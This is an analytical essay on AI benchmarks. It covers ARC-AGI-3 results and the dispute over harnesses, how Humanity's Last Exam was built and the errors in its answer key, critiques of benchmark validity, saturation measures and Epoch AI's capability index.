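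The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how the foundation studied 160 runs in the spring to find out why the models did so poorly. The runs were by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory of a game and play by it confidently. GPT-5.5 often found the right idea but didn't stick to it. In a game about reflection, it noticed that pieces moved as in a mirror, but then kept considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

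GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8 percent on 9 July. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, called this figure "scandalous" for a model that had achieved so much elsewhere, and said people usually score above 90 percent. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent.

### Was it the model or the harness?

OpenAI's staff were puzzled too, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, blames much of the failure on the foundation's harness, which did two things that hurt the model:

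- It threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn.
- Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, it deleted the oldest part. The model then lost track of its early moves as well.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that its own products use. One kept the reasoning, and the other replaced the deletion with "compaction", in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much text. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first with the official harness.

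This changes how to read the diagnosis from the spring, because a player who forgets every thought after each move would probably also keep returning to Tetris and Pong. However, OpenAI tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is a guess that the same settings would have helped GPT-5.5. They seem less likely to have helped Opus 4.7, which held on to its theories too firmly.

The ARC Prize Foundation chose a plain harness, the same for everyone, because it makes models comparable and doesn't hide their weaknesses behind software that engineers have tuned for each one. In September, the foundation added that the harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and that the model's output determines what goes in its notes. It believes that a future general AI "should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 under these conditions".

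Chollet conceded much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of it, but accepted general settings that every customer can use. He saw "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but found this acceptable as long as they report the settings and the cost.

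That seems the right place to draw the line, because retained reasoning gives a model no information about the games, and the human testers all remembered what they had just been thinking. A test that compares how models and people learn should not take away only the models' memory. The foundation's standard harness is still a fair test of how well a model manages when it must decide for itself what to write down, but a low score on it is poor evidence that a model can't learn.

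OpenAI's claim to have beaten Opus 5 is weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games, while Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on the semi-private games, which are harder. Before the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the semi-private ones with the same harness. If the new settings raised both scores by the same factor, it would have scored about 22 percent on the semi-private games, behind Opus 5.

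### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra five weeks later, and the foundation tested it both ways on the semi-private games. Its best score with the standard harness was 62.7 percent. It scored 99.9 percent with what ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, which keeps the reasoning and uses compaction. The higher-scoring run cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
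|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little, probably because a model without private reasoning has to reason in its visible notes, which the harness keeps. If so, the result supports OpenAI's explanation.

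In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) rightly warned against comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, as many had done after the launch, because the two models had used different harnesses. But the headline overstates the harness's role. On the standard harness, the record for OpenAI's models rose from 7.8 percent to 62.7 in eight weeks, which the harness can't explain. GPT-5.6 Sol had also had its memory restored in July and scored only 38.3 percent, on easier games. To reach 99.9 percent, Astra needed both the memory and whatever OpenAI had improved in the model.

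Astra learned the games faster than people did, by the foundation's own measure. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It recorded moves in a shorthand it made up while playing, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". ARC Prize admitted that it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could solve the games. Instead, leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

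Astra was far less efficient with money. Its best run cost about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while the human testers earned about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it. The action count also leaves out everything a model learned in training. A human tester has lived for decades but has read far less than Astra, and nobody knows how to measure the two kinds of experience on one scale. Chollet's formula requires such a scale, so Astra showed efficiency only within the game, which is just part of what he meant by intelligence.

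OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the launch the start of an "AGI era" (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The ARC Prize Foundation defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Results on a set of small abstract games are little evidence of AGI under OpenAI's definition, and OpenAI's announcement gave no score on GDPval, its own test of professional work. ARC Prize said that it was "not claiming" Astra was general AI even under the foundation's own definition. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most situations outside them lack.

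### The contest of 2026

The third version has fallen only with the adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when the foundation announced its 2026 results on 4 December, the best score with the standard harness was 81.2 percent, by Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the adapter and 70.3 percent without it, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 percent with it and 49.8 percent without it. These gaps matter because the foundation expects a future general AI to succeed with the standard harness.

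The contest systems run offline with limited computing. The best of them scored 72.6 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. On ARC-AGI-2, four teams passed 85 percent, the threshold for that test's grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent, while the previous year's winner scored 24 percent. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) notes that the score came from the hidden part of the test. No company's servers had received those puzzles, so Chen's score is the best evidence that leaks don't explain the saturation of ARC-AGI-2.

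Some contest entries were specialised, and they show how many of these puzzles can be solved with very little general ability. One model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* used no neural network. Its program searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13 percent of the public evaluation puzzles at a cost of a few thousandths of a cent each. That score would have placed about third in 2025, even though the test was designed to resist brute force.

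The highest scores came from more general methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87 percent on the contest's public leaderboard for the puzzles and 76 percent on the one for the games. It uses an openly available language model of 176 billion parameters, made to fit on a few graphics processors. On the games, the model keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out, and rereads them when its working memory fills up. Its parameters are never trained on the test games, so it learns each game only from these files and its recent history. Frieder credits the result to many small improvements rather than to any single idea.

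### Did each version move the goal?

A critic could say that Chollet built a test of general intelligence and twice built a new one after a machine passed the previous one. Whether that criticism is fair depends on what he and the foundation said before each result.

The foundation behind ARC-AGI had announced the second version before o3 passed the first. Its 2024 technical report, published two weeks before the o3 result, discussed the flaws of the original puzzles and the plan to replace them. Chollet had described the original set as unfinished in 2019. He took a risk when he predicted that o3 would do badly on ARC-AGI-2, since tests of the released model could have proved him wrong within months.

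ARC Prize gave even more notice of the third version. It published the first lessons from a preview of the games in August 2025, when models were still doing badly on the second version. It also listed ARC-AGI-3 as "Coming 2026" on the same page that called ARC-AGI-2 "the world's most important unbeaten benchmark". When ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize said that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's result. The charge that ARC Prize moved the goal therefore doesn't hold for these two versions.

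The fourth is harder to judge. In the September post that gave Astra's scores, ARC Prize wrote that it was "actively exploring" how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes better AI. By December it had a firmer plan. Faisal reports that the foundation aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and target an "invention gap", with tasks that call for new ideas and not only the use of known ones. The organisers reasoned that AI could now work through open problems once people had formalised them. This argument resembles the complaint that mathematics benchmarks always give the model its questions.

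Keeping to an announced plan is honest, but it made the series a poor warning signal. If the makers say beforehand that no score will be conclusive, and have the next test ready when a model passes, no result ever requires anyone to act. Chollet's own criterion, like the condition Yudkowsky complained about in 2017, will be met only once general AI exists, which is too late for a warning.

The series did give a different kind of signal in how long each gap between people and models lasted. The gap lasted five years on the first version, less than sixteen months on the second, and a little over five months on the third, with the adapter. Each time, the foundation could still find something that ordinary people did easily and models did badly, but it had to search more widely, moving from static puzzles to games without instructions.

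Inventing new ideas is a stranger choice for the next step, because most people don't find it easy, and Chollet's 2024 criterion was about tasks that are easy for regular people. If ARC-AGI-4 contains such tasks and models fail them, he can say that the gap is still there. But if the foundation has to rely on tasks that most of its human testers would fail too, his criterion will be close to being met.

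## What happened to Humanity's Last Exam?

ARC Prize looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for models. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, instead asked experts around the world for the hardest exam questions they could write. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) presented the result as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". Closed-ended means each question has one short answer that a program can mark. Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on MMLU and MATH, was one of the paper's senior authors.

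In the same paper, Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with checkable answers, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or general AI. The best model they tested got 13.4 percent, but they expected scores to rise quickly and thought it plausible that models would pass 50 percent by the end of 2025.

A year later, in January 2026, Nature published the work in less bold wording as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), with the two organisations and their contributors as authors. The article explains the old name and then uses only the initials, HLE. It replaces the preprint's "final" with "expert-level". The main text leaves out the forecast, whose deadline had just passed, but keeps the disclaimer about general AI. As with ARC-AGI, the makers had said in advance that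 no score would signal general AI.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

IntuitionLabs dates the call for questions to 15 September 2024. Scale AI funded prizes worth $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

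Question writers first had to test each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. This adversarial filtering was much stricter than MMLU-Pro's. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

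Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions and suggested improvements. The organisers and their most thorough reviewers chose the final set from about 6,000 candidates. Scale AI says the first public release had 3,000 questions. The organisers later paid readers for reporting mistakes and removed questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web. They settled on 2,500 public questions and kept a private set to check whether a model did suspiciously well on the public ones.

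Mathematics makes up 41 percent of the exam. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and one in seven includes a picture. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another gives a verse of Psalm 104 in Hebrew and asks which syllables end in a consonant according to recent research on its medieval pronunciation.

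### Low scores and high confidence

The makers also had each model give a confidence score with its answers. If a model gives 90 percent confidence for a batch of answers and 10 percent of them are right, the gap is 80 points. The calibration error is an average of these gaps that gives extra weight to the large ones. The table shows results for models without tools such as web search. The first five rows come from Phan and colleagues, the GPT-5 row from the Nature version, and the last two from Scale AI's figures of 1 May 2026, as reproduced in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article.

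| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | 8.5% | 73 |
| o3-mini (text-only questions) | 13.4% | 80 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51 |

GPT-4o got almost every question wrong while nearly always reporting high confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far more accurate, but its calibration error of 51 is what a model with the same accuracy would get by claiming 97 percent confidence in every answer.

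The filter partly explains both columns. A perfectly calibrated model is right nine times out of ten when it claims 90 percent confidence. If it is retested on only the questions it got wrong at that confidence, it will score about zero while still claiming 90 percent. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 took an exam built in roughly this way. Phan and colleagues acknowledged that the low scores were "partially by design" and warned against reading much into small gains near zero. Scores on such a test start near zero whatever models can do, which affects how alarming a later rise should be.

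The filter explains less about DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, since the makers had not used either to select questions. Both were still badly overconfident. They may have shared many of the older models' mistakes, but that seems unlikely to account for a gap of 70 or 80 points.

### Did models reach 50 percent in time?

Models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam depended on whether they could use tools. By mid-February 2025, Fortune (2025) was reporting large gains by deep research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web. Frank Downing, an investment researcher quoted in the article, thought those gains could soon look tiny if later models improved as fast on this exam as models had on earlier academic tests.

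Models met Phan and colleagues' forecast only with tools. Among the late-2025 models that *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested without tools, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 40.4 percent on the text-only questions. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists the company's own Federated AI system at 53.0 percent on 29 December 2025, at least two days before the forecast's deadline. Phan and colleagues hadn't said whether the forecast allowed tools, though all their own tests were of models without them.

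By April 2026, models from four companies had scored between 52 and 55 percent with tools. Claude Opus 4.7 got 54.7, compared with 36.2 in Scale AI's test without tools. Most of that gap probably comes from the tools, though different settings may explain some of it. The exam excludes questions that a quick search could answer, but an agent that runs many searches and reads the results can find much more than a quick search would. It could also come across the published answers, so a score with web access is weaker evidence of what a model knows or can work out.

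Models without tools caught up that summer. Artificial Analysis measured a score of 55.5 percent for Claude Fable 5 on the 2,158 text-only questions, the highest it lists for the original exam.

### Mistakes in the answer key

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that read scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. The audit used one of these agents and outside experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about half. The other 20 percent depended on interpretation.

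Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of chemistry, biology and health questions, which they added to their paper. They found that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. When they counted every answer that at least one expert disputed, the figure rose to 25 percent, close to what FutureHouse had found. They preferred the lower figure because one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that showed which answer was right, and because the question's writer deserved a chance to reply. For the whole public exam, they estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4 percent.

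They also pointed out that some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which nobody can look up. This may well explain why a reviewer would wrongly reject an answer. It is also a strange thing to want in an exam, because other people have no good way to check the answer.

The filter probably made the errors much more common. Suppose 3 percent of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100, had a wrong official answer. Models would seldom give the same wrong answer, so nearly all 2,100 would pass as questions too hard for AI and make up about 16 percent of the 13,000 that got through. Prize money rewarded people for stumping the models, which they could do with a mistaken answer as well as a hard problem. Reviewers had to catch these mistakes, but the exam's makers didn't expect them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's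 Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* makes the same point about the short reviews and adds that FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions with the help of experts and models. They accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided. The 668 understate how much of the exam was sound, because many of the revisions changed only the written explanation behind an answer, which doesn't affect scores. One revision that did matter was to a computer science question that asked how often a large model accepts the words a draft model proposes when the two models are identical. The official answer was "less than always", because the chip may use different software routines for the two models and get slightly different numbers, but in theory the answer is "always".

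Their test scores give a better idea of how many questions had faults that mattered. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4 to 52.5 percent, or 38 points, on the text-only questions whose wording or answer the team had changed. On all the text-only questions, it rose about 10 points. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 10/38 of the total, or roughly a quarter. Most other models' results give nearly the same fraction.

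Some of the overconfidence also disappeared. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions fell from 63 to 28, so the original key had often marked its confident, correct answers wrong. The improvement may be slightly overstated, because models helped flag the faulty questions and propose corrections, which could bias the new answers toward those that models tend to give.

These scores are also evidence about contamination. HLE's questions and answers are public, and a model that had memorised the answer key would repeat the key's mistakes. But GPT-5.2 matched the original key on only 14 percent of the faulty questions, compared with about 40 percent of the others. Part of this difference comes from the method, since the team was more likely to check an answer closely when models gave a different one. However, a model that had memorised the key would have given the same answer. Memorising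 therefore seems to have contributed little to scores up to early 2026. Nobody has published the same comparison for Fable 5.

### How high could a score go?

The makers' estimate suggests that a model that answered every sound question correctly and never matched a disputed answer would score about 85 percent. The true ceiling would be a bit higher if some of the disputed answers are right.

The Alibaba results suggest a lower ceiling. If a quarter of the text-only questions are faulty, a perfect model that got all of them wrong would score about 75 percent. It would probably do somewhat better, since Claude Opus 4.6 matched the original answer on 20 percent of the faulty questions, and some of the faults were only in the formatting, which a very capable model could work around. But the 689 undecided questions presumably include more wrong answers. A ceiling between 75 and 85 percent seems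 reasonable.

With that ceiling, Fable 5's 55.5 percent is between two-thirds and three-quarters of what any model could have scored. The best models still had valid questions left to solve, and their scores were far enough apart to rank them, so the exam wasn't saturated. But faulty questions would account for between a third and just over half of Fable 5's errors. Someone who took the best model's 44 percent failure rate as the distance left to expert level would have overestimated that distance by a lot.

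### Does it only test obscure facts?

The makers' rules left the exam open to this objection by letting contributors ask about trivia and local customs. The instructions also told reviewers that a handful of film and television questions were fine. In the forum thread *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Metacelsus complained that question writers had chosen "gotchas" over deep questions, and gave the example of a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element that theory predicts would be a solid. Physicists have produced only a few atoms of it.

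An exam with questions like this is a poor guide to how far models are behind people. Phan and colleagues wrote of a gap between models and "the expert human frontier", but they gave no human baseline. Presumably the writer of each question could answer it, and perhaps a few colleagues. That frontier is therefore the combined knowledge of nearly a thousand specialists, much like the expert estimate for MMLU. A professor of classics would probably have scored about as badly as GPT-4o outside their own subject, so the 3 percent that models got in early 2025 was no reason to think they were far from what a person can do.

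A newer version of the exam separates reasoning questions from knowledge questions, so it can be used to check whether the objection also undermines the later rise in scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78 percent of the reasoning questions right. On the knowledge questions, Opus 5.5 got 58 percent and Astra got 50 percent. If models had improved mainly by picking up trivia, we would expect their knowledge scores to be higher than their reasoning scores. The early results had a similar pattern. Among text-only questions, o3-mini got 18.6 percent right in mathematics and 5.2 percent in the humanities and social sciences. Obscure facts therefore explain the models' remaining errors better than they explain their improvement.

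A model could therefore reason as well as any scientist and still lose marks on a question about hummingbird tendons. Even with every mistake in the answer key corrected, gains near the top of the scale may be a weaker signal of general ability than gains in the middle were.

### The smaller exam that replaced it

The newer version is called HLE-Diamond. On 27 October 2026, it replaced the full exam in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI made HLE-Diamond themselves. It has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and models answer them without tools.

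The announcement calls the new set "refined" and gives no further reason. The audits are an obvious one, since faulty questions may account for much of what the best models got wrong. A less likely reason is that scores had come too close to the ceiling. After the first complaints, the makers had already promised HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting and adding to, so that researchers could switch to it when models neared the ceiling of the original.

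Claude Opus 5.5 led on HLE-Diamond in October with 68 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60. The questions have changed since Fable 5 scored 55.5, and a cleaner set should have a higher ceiling, so the 12-point difference should not be read as improvement. The October scores may be out of date. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, that model came out in November and leads the overall index with 65 points, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5 when the new index launched.

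Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original HLE among its legacy tests, along with GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. Several of the 14 tests on the list, including the physics test CritPt and the programming test FrontierCode 1.1, are there because a newer version has replaced them, so being listed doesn't always mean that models have beaten a test. HLE is closer to these than to GPQA, where the best models had only a handful of questions left to solve.

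The claim that HLE would be the last exam of its kind has partly held up. Tests in which models use tools, for example to change code or do scientific work in a terminal, now make up 70 percent of the index. HLE-Diamond, which consists of questions from HLE, counts for 10 percent. But researchers have kept writing closed-ended tests. Artificial Analysis's own set of 3,000 factual questions counts for another 15 percent, and in November 2026 a team at Google published *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions that people find easy.

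## Do the scores measure general ability?

Correcting a benchmark's answer key and hiding its questions makes the scores more accurate, but it doesn't show that they measure general ability. Even if every mistake in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam were fixed, the scores might measure only how well models answer exam questions. A well-known argument that no benchmark can measure general ability dates from 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out.

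### The case against "general" benchmarks

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues thought that benchmarks for "language understanding" or "visual understanding" rest on the same mistake. Each is a finite collection of tasks that somebody put together for their own particular reasons, and adding more tasks doesn't make it complete.

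Their examples were ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, the language test that models beat within a year. GLUE's makers got 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely for practical reasons such as licensing trouble and awkward formats. This left eight or nine tasks, and in each, a model classifies a sentence or a pair of sentences. In ImageNet, 45 percent of the photographs came from the United States and about 1 percent each from China and India. Searching for "wedding" in Hindi instead of English would have produced a very different set of pictures.

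People still drew broad conclusions from such tests. When a Microsoft model passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE in January 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues set general AI aside and discussed only claims about a single skill, such as vision. But a claim about general AI is broader than one about language understanding, so if GLUE can't support the second, it can't support the first.

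The argument is weak where it relies on benchmarks being finite. An opinion poll is also finite, and it can still represent a country if the pollsters choose people well. The argument is stronger where it concerns how tasks are chosen. Nobody has a list of all the intellectual tasks people can do, so nobody can draw a fair sample of them. In practice, benchmark makers use what they can get. MMLU, for example, used free practice papers.

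In the same paper, Raji and colleagues also wrote that the deep learning movement would not have been possible without ImageNet, and that BERT, a breakthrough language model, first proved itself on GLUE. Both tests were poor measures of what they were said to measure, but they helped identify methods that later worked on many other tasks, much as the Winograd schemas did in 2019. Raji and colleagues saw a danger in benchmarks' influence on research, because chess had once led researchers to spend years on tree search at the expense of other problems.

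Four years later, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how common these faults are. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Then 29 experts answered the same list of questions about each one.

| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they were testing | 78% |
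| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53% |
| Compared it with tests of similar abilities | 35% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Used error margins or statistical tests | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

When benchmark makers defined the ability they were testing, almost half of the definitions were contested. A typical benchmark therefore measures a disputed ability and has no human baseline or margin of error.

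The reviewers' judgments were somewhat rough. Only 46 of the papers had two reviewers, whose agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024, before Humanity's Last Exam and the later versions of ARC-AGI. More importantly, most rows in the table show missing evidence rather than evidence that a test is bad. A benchmark may still measure the right thing even if its makers never compared it with anything.

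Bean and colleagues worked through one case in full, the school mathematics test GSM8K, and judged it "generally valid" for school mathematics. They doubted the claim that it measures logical reasoning in general. They also thought contamination had probably raised scores over time. That is true of some models, but the leading models' scores hardly dropped on a fresh copy of the test. They noted that AIME organisers choose convenient numbers because contestants may not use calculators, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will do with inconvenient ones.

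### What would show that a test is valid?

Psychologists have had this problem for over a century, because nobody can measure reasoning directly. They look for indirect evidence, and Bean and colleagues recommend that AI researchers do the same.

One kind of evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure is agreement with other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of MATH, FrontierMath and the AIME, whose scores should converge if all three measure mathematical reasoning. They should also agree less with tests of something else, since we could learn nothing about mathematics in particular from a test that agreed equally well with everything. Another kind of evidence is prediction. For example, people who do well on a driving test should have fewer accidents. Scores should also stay about the same when someone rewords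 a question without changing its meaning.

It is hard to check a test of general ability by comparing it with other tests. Such a test should agree with tests of every kind, but a test that only recorded how new a model is would too.

### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Saturation makes it even harder to check whether scores measure general ability, because a test on which the leading models all score the same gives no ranking of them to compare with other measures. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens among 60 widely used text benchmarks. It uses the usual definition of saturation, but takes the highest score any model has reached as the ceiling.

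To put a number on it, they take the gap between the best model and the fifth-best and divide it by the margin of error on that gap. Calling the result *R*, their saturation index is

e^(−R²),

which is 1 when the five models tie and close to 0 when the gap is much larger than the error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they call high, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more.

That count depends a lot on how one calculates the error. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 95 percent and the fifth-best scores 93. With the usual formula the index is 0.24, which is low. Akhtar and colleagues didn't want a few enormous tests to dominate the results, so they used the square root of the number of questions. The 400 questions then count as 20, and the index rises to 0.93. When they tried the usual formula on their own data, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in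 the same band, out of five, though the order from most to least saturated hardly changed. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure, less reliable than the order.

The index also compares models only with each other. Five models stuck at 30 percent would look as saturated as five at 95 percent, and FrontierMath would probably have counted as highly saturated at its launch, when every model scored close to zero. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation rather than saturation, but they concede that the two are often hard to tell apart.

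A study of 56 public and four private tests found no meaningful difference between the two groups, and concluded that benchmark makers shouldn't rely on secrecy to keep a test useful. Four private tests are too few to rule out a sizeable difference, but the conclusion fits ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, which models saturated even though most or all of the problems that counted were unpublished. Keeping problems secret prevents leaks, but models can still get better at the subject.

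Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55 percent were saturated, compared with 43 percent of those under two, but the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually tune their models to any test that stays the same for long enough. But models have also had more time to improve since the older tests came out, and the two explanations can't be separated with this data. Larger tests were less saturated, but that follows partly from the formula, in which more questions mean a smaller margin of error. Tests curated by experts seemed to last longer than others of the same age, though models have since saturated the first two versions of one example, ARC-AGI.

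Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test is valid, saturation means that models can do the task, so they don't treat saturation as a fault.

### Why scores rise together

Different benchmarks rank models in similar orders. Epoch AI compared the rankings from 17 benchmarks on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same field, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different fields. The benchmarks therefore pass the first half of the psychologists' check easily but do rather badly on the second, since the ranking from a mathematics test matches the ranking from a coding test almost as well as it matches the ranking from another mathematics test.

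This agreement is the reason Epoch AI thinks it can merge benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As Epoch AI explains, the method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, which describes how quickly scores climb as capability grows. The expected score is then

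1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability (*C*) equals a test's difficulty (*D*) should score 50 percent. The expected score rises to 88 percent when *a*(*C* − *D*) is 2 and to 98 percent when it is 4. Beyond that, even large gains in capability barely raise the score, so the test is saturated. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores.

Epoch AI's index now uses 41 benchmarks and relies on models tested on several of them to put the scores on a common scale. Suppose an early model was tested only on MMLU, a recent one only on GPQA, and GPT-4 on both. GPT-4's two scores show how much harder GPQA is, so the index can compare the early model with the recent one, though they have no test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, also uses it to look for sudden accelerations in progress, which no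 single test could show for long before models neared its maximum score.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3, reports that an index with a single number per model closely predicted most models' individual scores. In a separate analysis, the weighted mix of benchmarks that best explained the variation between models accounted for about half of it. Every benchmark had a positive weight in that mix, and GPQA Diamond had the largest. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically explains a similar share of the variation in human scores, 40 to 60 percent.

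Correlated scores don't show that models have general intelligence in the sense that people do. Among children aged four to fourteen, height, vocabulary and skill at catching a ball are correlated because older children are ahead on all three, but teaching a child new words doesn't make the child taller. AI models differ in age too, and newer ones are usually trained better and with more computing power. Epoch AI warns that this inflates the correlations it finds between tests. Its data on some tests run from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost anything.

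Epoch AI's post describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. AlphaGo looked like the contingent world because it could only play Go. Early language models looked like the deep one, since training them just to predict web text let them beat specialized systems on one language task after another.

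The "Claudiness" in the title is some evidence for the contingent world. After the main factor, the analysis found a weaker second one, of borderline statistical significance, that favoured models good at using computers and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague looked at it and said, "it's Claude". Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. Claude Fable 5 led FrontierMath the following year, so the weakness didn't last, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic worked on mathematics specifically or the improvement was a by-product of other work. Differences between fields persist. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model led the overall index with 166 points but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software.

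ARC-AGI scores barely moved for four years while MMLU scores doubled, but under the index's formula a single ability could still explain both. Scores on a test that is hard for models stay near zero until the models' capability comes close to the test's difficulty, and then rise quickly, as they did with o3. ARC-AGI does show that the common factor, whatever it is, orders tasks by how hard they are for models, which differs from how hard they are for people. Children can solve many ARC-AGI puzzles, while few adults could pass MMLU.

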